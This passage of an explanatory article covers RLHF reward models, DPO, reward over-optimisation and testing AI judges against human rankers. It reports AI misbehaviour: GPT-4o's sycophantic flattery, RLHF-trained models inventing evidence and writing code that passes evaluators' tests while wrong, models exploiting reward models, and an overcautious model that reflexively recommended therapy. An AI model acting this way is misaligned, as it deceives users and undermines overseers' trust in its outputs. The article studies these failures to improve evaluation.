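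Meta's rankers also rated how strongly they preferred a response. The developers subtracted a margin based on this rating from the score difference, so the judge had to score the two responses further apart when the preference was clear. Their larger set of margins ranged from 0 for "negligibly better" to 3 for "significantly better". It raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but raised overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

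### From scores to a new model

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the judge picks the best of n candidates for each prompt, and the model then trains on the winners as if people had written them. All the candidates in a round come from the same version of the model, so what it learns can't improve its candidates until the next round.

Reinforcement learning updates the model as it goes. At each step the model writes new responses, the judge scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so training tries to maximise the average of

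r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting models give to response y. The ideal result is a model in which π is proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β). With β = 1, for example, a response that scores two points more than another becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns this result around. If π has the ideal form, the score r must equal β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the score difference goes into the reward model's loss, which leaves

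−log σ(β log(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x))).

The developer can fit the language model directly to the rankings, without a separate reward model. This is simpler, but in the basic version of this method the model learns only from ranked pairs collected in advance.

An AI judge already makes most of the individual selections in rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning for Llama 2, the judges scored 512 new responses at each step, and a run lasted 200 to 400 steps. People didn't rank any of those responses, but the judges were trained on human rankings, which set the standard for the scores. Meta's developers also used the judges' scores to choose among variants in each round, and asked people to check only the major versions.

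### Anthropic's weekly loop

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop that Anthropic ran, mostly with language models of 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers asked a model for help with any task they liked. At each turn they saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

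The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons used a model with no training on rankings. Anthropic then trained a reward model on the early data and used it to pick the best of several responses, usually 16, to show crowdworkers. This stage produced another 52,000 comparisons. In the final stage, crowdworkers compared models trained by reinforcement learning, which Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. This added 22,000 comparisons.

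For each update, the researchers combined the new comparisons with the old ones, trained a new reward model on all of them, and used it to train a new chat model from the original starting point. They often had crowdworkers compare several snapshots at once, taken from different weeks and points in training. This showed which snapshots were improving and restored some of the variety that reinforcement learning removes.

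Bai and colleagues trained two chat models on equal numbers of comparisons to check that the improvement did not come only from more data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. The result supports ranking responses from better models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weekly updates, because a third of the second model's comparisons came from the best-of-16 stage.

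The judge's task became harder as the responses improved. Anthropic's final reward model predicted 74% of the crowdworkers' choices in the first stage, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. Its scores also overestimated how much people would prefer the later snapshots. Much of this error arose because the model scored single responses added to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers judged conversations that the competing snapshots had helped to write.

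Earlier in the project, some models started recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the harmlessness data. Because crowdworkers always picked the more harmful response, the comparisons included many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful answers to difficult requests. A bland refusal could therefore get an excellent score. Anthropic partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

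### Llama 2's five versions

Meta ran a much larger loop, in which rankers made 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. For each comparison, a ranker wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants, chose one, and said how much better it was. Before each round of training, the developers collected new rankings of responses from the latest models, because a judge's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar responses. The developers produced five successive versions of the chat model. They used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning until version 4, then added reinforcement learning.

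Version 3 was worse than its predecessors at some tasks, such as writing poems that rhyme, even though the model was improving overall. Touvron and colleagues noticed this by reading its responses. They had trained version 3 only on responses from version 2, which may have weakened skills that rarely appeared in the winning responses. For later versions, they also trained on the best responses from all earlier versions. They say this solved the problem, but they give no figures and did not establish the cause.

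An overall win rate can hide a loss like this. Suppose poems make up 1% of prompts, and a new version's win rate on them drops from 50% to 20%. Its overall win rate drops by only 0.3 percentage points. Detecting the overall drop would take more than 200,000 comparisons on all kinds of prompts, but detecting the drop on poems would take only about 20 comparisons on poems.

Meta trained separate judges for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. Both judges were much more accurate when people had a strong preference.

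| How people rated the preferred response | Helpfulness judge | Safety judge |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clearest pairs matters most. This makes sense while training is removing bad responses, but less so once most candidates are good. As the models improved, the share of pairs that rankers could barely separate rose sharply, and the share with a clear winner fell. This shift lowers a judge's average accuracy even if the judge gets no worse at any kind of pair. If the four categories of clarity had equal numbers of pairs, the helpfulness judge would be right 66% of the time. If their shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from clearest to least clear, it would be right 62% of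 the time.

The developers also checked whether the judges were drifting from human preferences. They compared the judges' scores with ratings from three people per response, tracked the scores of another judge trained on public data, and put the previous version into the next round of rankings. They found no drift and suggest that the regular updates may have prevented it.

AI judges may still have rated the final Llama 2 model more favorably than people did. GPT-4 chose it over ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. People chose Llama 2 in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, a win rate of about 53% for Llama 2 when ties are excluded. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

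Some newer open models depend less on human rankings. DeepSeek trained R1, its 2025 reasoning model, on mathematics and code using fixed rules that checked the answer or ran the program. It used reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them with longer training. For Olmo 3, also from 2025, the Allen Institute for AI applied DPO to many pairs that nobody had ranked, treating a large model's response as better than a much smaller model's.

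### How over-optimisation looks

Training against a reward model favours responses that benefit from its mistakes, but measuring this over-optimisation with people would take a very large number of rankings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of people. The researchers used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller judges on these labels, used the judges to select responses or train a chat model, and tracked how the resulting responses scored on the gold model.

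The small judges' scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the new model and the starting model. The gain in gold score, R, closely followed

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n;
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α and β are constants fitted to each method and judge, and this β is unrelated to the penalty above. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

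The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If d and the gain are each divided by their values at the peak, each method's curve has the same shape for any α and β.

| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
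| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |

Stopping early therefore sacrifices little of the gain. If best-of-n peaks at 1,000 candidates, choosing from 11 would give about three quarters of the maximum gain. The table can't show which method is better, because reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain.

Larger judges and more data both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the judges did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not. A larger chat model gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

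Adding a penalty for divergence raised the small judge's score at any given distance, but not the gold score. It had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings, and Touvron and colleagues found such a penalty useful for keeping training stable and making the judge harder to exploit. A penalty conveniently limits how far the model moves, but the developer still has to choose the limit.

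Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because the judge is scoring responses unlike any in its training data. If the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would not fall. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the judge may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

The experiment treated the gold model's preferences as correct by definition, so it measured how far a judge can depart from the rankings that trained it, but not how far rankings depart from true quality. Human rankers make mistakes that also influence the training, so true quality could start to fall sooner with them.

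Gao and colleagues also calculated what fresh rankings might add. Suppose the developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new judge for each. If every judge has the same α and β, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Five rounds would gain 2.6 times as much as a single round at the distance where the single round would peak. The formula implies that enough rounds could produce a gain of any size, so it must fail at some point, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, α and β probably get worse as the model improves, since both Anthropic's and Meta's judges had more trouble telling better responses apart.

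### Later work on the curves

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate judge to exploit, but over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. The curve used to describe over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence from the starting model, but did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

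Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer should go with a given number of rankings. They assume that the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the expected gain cannot exceed

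σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with M comes from counting the responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the rankings contain no information about any others. Even a perfect judge could only pick the best of these relevant responses, so the limit on best-of-n gains, √(2 log n) standard deviations, applies here with n equal to about 2pM.

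The returns from additional rankings therefore diminish quickly. With p = 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 10%. The increase also justifies about 2.3 more units of divergence, equivalent to choosing from ten times as many candidates.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained smaller judges on those labels. The best achievable gold score rose roughly in line with √(log M), even when added noise reversed a third of the labels, though log M fitted about equally well for the smallest judge. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the wider range of prompts. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a chat model, so it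 is uncertain how well the result applies to a full loop.

Aouad and colleagues also cite studies that reduced over-optimisation by combining several judges or by lowering uncertain scores. According to one of them, combining judges helps but does not eliminate the problem.

### When to refresh, how far to go and when to stop

It is safest to collect new rankings before each round of training, using responses from the latest model. A developer who holds back 1,000 pairs from each batch, as Meta did, can measure the judge's accuracy to within about three percentage points. She should compare accuracy with the previous batch separately for clear pairs and close pairs, because the overall figure also depends on the mix. If accuracy has fallen on the clear pairs, the judge needs more training data before it selects any more responses.

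A test from Anthropic's project can reveal a problem between batches without any new rankings. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a judge to each half, and trained a chat model against one of the judges. The two judges gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. A gap like this is a good reason to stop, but its absence is weaker evidence that training is going well, because both judges learn any bias the rankers share.

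To decide how far to optimise, the developer can save checkpoints during training and have people compare each with the starting model on new prompts. In principle, Gao and colleagues' formula could use the results to estimate where the gold score peaks. Suppose that after reinforcement learning, checkpoints at divergences of 4 and 16 win 62% and 65% of their comparisons. If the log-odds of winning stand in for the gold score, the fitted curve peaks at a divergence of about 23. If the second checkpoint had won 68%, the peak would be above 200. With 780 comparisons per checkpoint, luck alone could produce the difference between 65% and 68%.

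The estimated peak is therefore too uncertain to use as a target. A better rule is to keep the earliest checkpoint that people like about as much as the best one. The developer should then retest that checkpoint with new rankings to remove the winner's curse.

The loop has stopped working when a new version no longer beats the previous one in a human comparison whose size was fixed in advance. Before accepting a version that does win, the developer should test it separately on skills that few prompts require, such as rhyming. Keeping good responses from older versions in the training data makes these skills less likely to disappear.

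Rankers may also become unable to tell which response is better in most pairs. Harder prompts or rankers with more expertise may help. Meta's rankers moved from simple prompts to more complex ones during the project. If neither helps, another round will mostly select on noise and on superficial preferences the rankers share. The responses may still differ in quality, because two legal arguments can look equally convincing to a ranker even though one relies on a case that a higher court has overturned.

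## When human rankings stop tracking quality

Suppose rankers compare two legal arguments, one of which relies on an overturned case. Their rankings can fail in three ways. They may guess because they can't tell which argument is better. They may prefer the bad argument for reasons unrelated to the law, such as its length, confident tone or flattery. Or the bad argument may convince them that the overturned case is still good law.

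Only guessing reliably shows up as disagreement between rankers.

| Failure | Agreement between rankers | Accuracy where the answer is known | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankers cannot tell | Close to 50% | Close to 50% | People change their verdicts when they judge the same pair again |
| Rankers reward the wrong thing | Often high | Below 50% when the rewarded feature favours the worse response | The longer or more flattering of two equally good responses usually wins |
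| Rankers believe something false | Often high | Below 50% on persuasive wrong answers | Approval rises but correctness does not |

A developer can tell guessing from differences in taste by having the same people judge some pairs again a week later. They will mostly repeat their choices if those reflect taste, but not if they were guessing.

### Users who liked a flattering model

OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

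The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. The two Stockfish simplifications caused a similar problem when combined, but a match could measure the damage. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures, so it's unclear how much the votes contributed.

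Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

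Users probably did like the model, so a larger A/B test would not have helped. In its first post on the withdrawal, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good. This gives expert testers more influence, which helps only if they notice problems that users miss.

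### What lay raters miss

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared lay and expert ratings of emotional support. GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers were especially interested in endorsement, which includes agreeing with the user's explanation of events or moral judgement of other people. Two AI judges scored the replies. By their scores, the replies written as a friend agreed with the user's explanation 13 percentage points more often than those written as a therapist.

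The researchers then showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults, with about three people rating each. The raters looked for specific behaviours and scored each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Two clinically trained coders independently checked 60 of the same replies. Both coders found endorsement in 30 instances, but a majority of the lay raters judging each instance found it in only 18 of those. The lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with average scores of 2.87 and 2.78.

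The lay raters also disagreed with one another. A single rater's endorsement score had a reliability of 0.08, where 1 would be perfect. By the standard formula for averaging raters, a developer would need about 46 people per reply to reach a reliability of 0.8. Even then, the average might not reflect what the experts saw.

The expert standard was also unreliable, as the two coders' agreement on endorsement was only 0.40. With 30 instances, the true share that lay raters catch could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Endorsement isn't always a fault, since someone who has been treated unfairly may need to hear it. Chi and colleagues showed that helpfulness ratings can hide a difference in behaviour, but they did not measure how the replies affected anyone, so it remains unknown which replies would do people more good.

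### Wrong answers that persuade

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human preferences makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

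Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten and could run the code. Each group judged answers to 250 questions from models before and after training, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

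| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. In one case evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which suggests that the answers persuaded them, since people who merely couldn't tell would be wrong about half the time. A panel of three evaluators deciding by majority would have made the problem worse. If all wrong answers were equally convincing and the evaluators judged independently, the panel would have approved 45% of the wrong answers before training on Arena votes and 79% afterwards.

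The evaluators made a real effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but often passed every test the evaluators thought of.

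However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the training. The passages were about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, but the program cut them to fewer than 500 before giving them to the model. GPT-4o judged that in 86–88% of cases the shortened passage lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short.

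Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with Arena votes, using full passages, a newer model and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model exploited its judge. When they shortened the passages as in the original experiment but kept the other changes, the model learned little but still didn't exploit the judge. So the shortened passages do not fully explain the original result, which also seems to depend on the older model or the style of prompting. They did not repeat the other two experiments or the human evaluation.

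The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study approved more wrong answers, and their error rates are good evidence of how people can fail. The study is much weaker evidence that ordinary preference training causes this failure. It is most relevant when neither the model nor its judge can determine the correct answer, because sounding right is then the easiest way to earn a reward.

### How volume persuades

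Wen and colleagues used models that were small by current standards. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI system.

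Compared with an unrelated chat, random members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and AI systems by about 14. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they raised agreement by 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement. In a separate experiment, people gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to AI than after an unrelated chat. Canvassers increased donations by 7 pence.

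Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also couldn't spot inaccuracy, since the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly they felt that the partner had lied or made things up.

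People discussing politics with a determined persuader felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Comparing two chatbot answers is a different situation, but it would still be risky to rely on rankers to mark down a long answer full of false details. A developer can reduce this risk by comparing answers of similar length, although this penalises answers that need more space.

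### Expert panels

Experts can recognise some errors that other people miss. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at conversations with replies that experts considered dismissive. In 48% of these conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the reply showed understanding or validated the other person's feelings. No two experts disagreed this way.

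Recruiting people who call themselves experts may not be enough to get accurate judgments. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" was singular or plural in a text. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't and 80.8% for local students with the relevant background. Giving rankers a short test on items with known answers is a better way to choose them than asking about their qualifications.

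Expert grading is slow. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Sovrano AI, 47 business experts spent over 4,000 hours grading six models' answers to 413 management questions. Each grader needed about five hours per question, or 50 minutes per answer. At that pace, the 780 pairwise comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate would take 1,300 hours.

The experts often disagreed as well. The rank correlation between two experts' orderings of the same answers was 0.34, so they agreed on about two pairs in three. These disagreements probably weren't all errors. An expert's ranking matched the same person's detailed scores much better, with a correlation of 0.77, so the experts may have had consistent but different priorities. If the disagreements came only from independent errors, each expert would be right about 79% of the time. The experts' agreement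 rose to 0.43 when Arnal and colleagues ranked the answers by how many items each satisfied on a checklist written for that question. The gain is modest, and it depends on the checklist's author having thought of the right items.

### Checking rankings against facts and outcomes

A developer can check some of the winning answers much more carefully than the rankers did. If 10% of one version's winning answers contain a serious factual error and 20% of the next version's do, she would need to check about 200 winning answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. She should also check losing answers, because if they are more accurate than the winners, the rankers are rewarding something other than accuracy.

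A program can do part of the checking. Hackenburg and colleagues used one to extract factual claims from every persuader's messages and verify them by searching the web. That is how they found that people were as receptive to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. Fact-checking is less useful against a misleading selection of true claims. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, a simple search would have exposed quotations that the model invented, but not real ones that it took out of context.

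Developers can also mix in items with known answers and track the rankers' accuracy over time. If the rankers' approval of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70%, as it did in one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting the change with about 65 wrong answers per round. The wrong answers should come from the current model, because rankers who still catch an older model's obvious errors may miss the current model's more convincing ones.

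Good answers can also be used to check graders. Arnal and colleagues slipped expert answers to 33 of the questions in with the models' answers, and the graders ranked the expert answers first 74% of the time. The expert answers met the benchmark's passing standard 92% of the time, against 57% for the best model on the full set of questions. This suggests that the graders could recognise professional work, but the comparison favours the expert answers, because the same person wrote the question, the checklist and the expert answer, and had to revise the question until an AI model did badly on it.

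Known answers are easiest to find in mathematics and programming, where human opinions are least needed. For advice, the closest equivalent is what happens later, and ratings can change a great deal with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A loop that selected for immediate changes of opinion would have selected mostly for changes that didn't last.

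Waiting months for results would slow a loop to one or two rounds a year. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight instead of waiting for it, though a simulation is only as good as its predictions. A practical compromise is to use immediate rankings in each round and follow up with a sample of users later. If people who preferred an answer regret taking its advice, the developer can change what she asks rankers to reward in later rounds.

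### Critiques and debate

AI can also help rankers while they judge. In the simplest version, a model writes a critique of each response, which the ranker reads before choosing. In a debate, one model defends a response and another attacks it. Checking a specific objection should be easier than finding the problem unaided. For example, a ranker who would never have suspected that the case had been overturned could check it in a minute once a critic pointed it out.

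A critic can mislead rankers in the same ways as the original response. It may invent a flaw, overwhelm the ranker with minor complaints or confidently defend a mistake it shares with the model it is checking. If the developer rewards the critic for changing rankers' minds, selection will favour persuasive critiques whether or not they are right.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier debate experiments with human judges and reports mixed results. The first studies used reading questions like Wen and colleagues' and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. A later study found that debate helped when skilled people argued the two sides, but not when GPT-4 did. Results have been better when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, which makes sense because the judge then has more to learn from them.

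Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model judging whether its answers were correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that saw each solution and argued against it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes for the solution, and the critic's was the share against. Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed close to its peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

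The debate models trained more slowly, which may explain some of the delay before problems appeared. Debate also worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. Without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues used limits of up to 150 words, and acknowledge that these may prevent the critic from fully explaining a real error. Hackenburg and colleagues' result was similar, so short critiques are worth trying with human rankers, though nobody knows whether the same limits would suit them.

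A developer can measure whether critiques help by having rankers judge items with known answers before and after reading them. Suppose rankers are right 70% of the time without critiques, and critiques lead them to correct half of their mistakes. Accuracy rises to 78% if the critiques also lead them to abandon a tenth of their correct verdicts, but only to 71% if they abandon a fifth, which is hardly worth the extra reading. The developer should repeat the test whenever the critic changes, and use items with subtle errors, since Wen and colleagues note that most research on such aids has not tested them on misleading errors.

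### What an AI judge inherits

A reward model learns any bias its rankers share, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and applies it to every response it scores.

Testing an AI judge against similar human rankings can give it a higher score for repeating the rankers' mistakes. Suppose rankers pick the better response 90% of the time on four fifths of pairs, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where the worse response is more persuasive. A judge that always picked the better response would agree with a ranker 78% of the time. A judge that always picked the response most rankers prefer would agree 86% of the time, despite being wrong on every pair where the worse response is more persuasive. A developer who chose the judge that agreed with people more often would therefore choose the less accurate one.

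In Wen and colleagues' programming task, a judge that ran only the two simplest tests would have agreed with the students more than one that ran the full set, even though the researchers defined a correct program as one that passed the full set. Passing the two simplest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, compared with only 0.49 for passing the full set. The 0.59 was almost as high as the correlation between one student's verdicts and another's, which was 0.63.

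An AI judge's disagreement with people is just as hard to interpret. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 and human reviewers scored 70 research proposals from student teams. GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to the teams that had worked with AI, while the human reviewers scored both groups about the same. The judge may have been biased towards AI-assisted work or may have detected something the reviewers missed, and the scores alone can't show which.

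An AI judge can agree with experts more closely than lay rankers do. In Chi and colleagues' study, two AI judges that followed a detailed rubric agreed with the experts' average on endorsement at 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the lay average. The judges may still share blind spots with the model that wrote the replies. The developer could check the judges only because she had expert labels to compare them with. For pairs that ordinary rankers judge badly, a human reference set needs labels from experts with enough time, from answer keys or from later outcomes.

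## Testing whether an AI judge can replace human rankers

A developer should test an AI judge on the decision it will make, using responses from her current variants and labels from people she has reason to trust. A judge can match those labels most of the time and still rank the variants in the wrong order, so high agreement isn't enough.

### The decision and the reference set

An AI judge can pick one response from several, compare two variants, label pairs for training, or discard the weakest half of a batch. These decisions need different levels of accuracy. With the scientific proposals, for example, a judge that was good at discarding weak proposals would have been poor at picking a single winner. Before the test, the developer should therefore write down which decision she wants to hand over and how well the judge must do, because she may lower the standard if she sets it after seeing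 the results.

She then builds a human reference set. The prompts should be a random sample of those used in the loop, and the responses should come from the current variants at their usual settings. If the judge will choose among four responses, each item should contain four responses to one prompt. Easy items, such as a good response paired with a deliberately broken one, raise the judge's agreement with people but don't test the choices it will make in the loop.

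At least three people should label each item independently, so the developer can see how often they agree. The labelers should be experts if ordinary rankers judge the items badly.

Developers usually improve a judge by rewriting its instructions until it agrees better with people. The winner's curse applies here too, because the highest-scoring of 20 sets of instructions will look better than it is. The developer should use part of the reference set to choose the instructions and keep the rest for the final test.

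She should also fix the judge's version, instructions and temperature before that test. Some judges reverse some of their verdicts even when nothing else changes. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts at a temperature of 1.

### How often people agree with each other

Whether 75% agreement with people is good for a judge depends on how often people agree with each other. Suppose each pair of responses has a right answer and two people choose the same response 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, each person is right about 82% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with either of them only about 82% of the time. A judge that agrees with them 75% of the time, and makes its own independent mistakes, is right about 90% of the time, which makes it more accurate than they are. If the judge shares people's biases,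 this calculation overstates its accuracy.

Comparing the judge with a majority vote while comparing people with one another unfairly favors the judge. In the same example, a judge exactly as accurate as one person would agree with a single person 70% of the time but with a majority of three 76%. The developer can avoid this by leaving one person out and checking whether that person or the judge agrees more often with the others.

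*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports that MT-Bench's AI judges agreed with experts 85% of the time in the comparison of six models on 80 questions. This influential early figure leaves out ties. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) counted a tie as a third possible verdict. The experts then agreed with each other only 66% of the time, and GPT-4o matched their majority verdict 68% of the time. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly useful as a warning that agreement depends heavily on how researchers treat ties.

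The developer should also measure the judge's agreement with people separately for clear and close pairs, since Meta's judges for Llama 2 were little better than chance on the closest ones. People also disagree more on close pairs, so she should compare the judge with a left-out person within each group.

Agreement can also differ between criteria. In Calderon and colleagues' tests on images of skin lesions, every judge did well enough on colour to replace a person, but the judges did poorly on shape. On summaries, most judges could replace a person in rating coherence and relevance, but not fluency or consistency with the source. A developer with results like these could let the judge rate coherence while people continue to check summaries against their sources.

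### Order, length and authorship

Dorner and colleagues cite research showing that AI judges are sensitive to the order of the options, prefer long responses and lists regardless of quality, and rate their own responses too highly. The developer can test for each of these biases with the reference set.

To test for order effects, she shows the judge each pair twice, swapping the responses the second time. If the judge picks whichever response comes first in 15% of pairs and whichever comes second in 5%, the first response wins 55% of comparisons between equally good variants. Judging every pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties removes this advantage, but takes twice as many judgments. She should also repeat some pairs without swapping them, because a judge that often changes its verdict at random will look sensitive to order.

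To test whether the judge favors longer responses, she can use pairs that careful rankers consider equally good. A fair judge would pick the longer response in about half of them. If the judge picks it in 65 of 100, length is very probably affecting its verdicts.

Correcting for length without this check can make a judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* describes a correction that helped on a set of pairs where length was misleading. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human scores, length correlated with those scores at 0.79, and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the judge found 58% of the top two answers before the correction and 52% after it. But Nectar's reference rankings come from GPT-4, so that result may only show that two AI judges both rank long answers higher.

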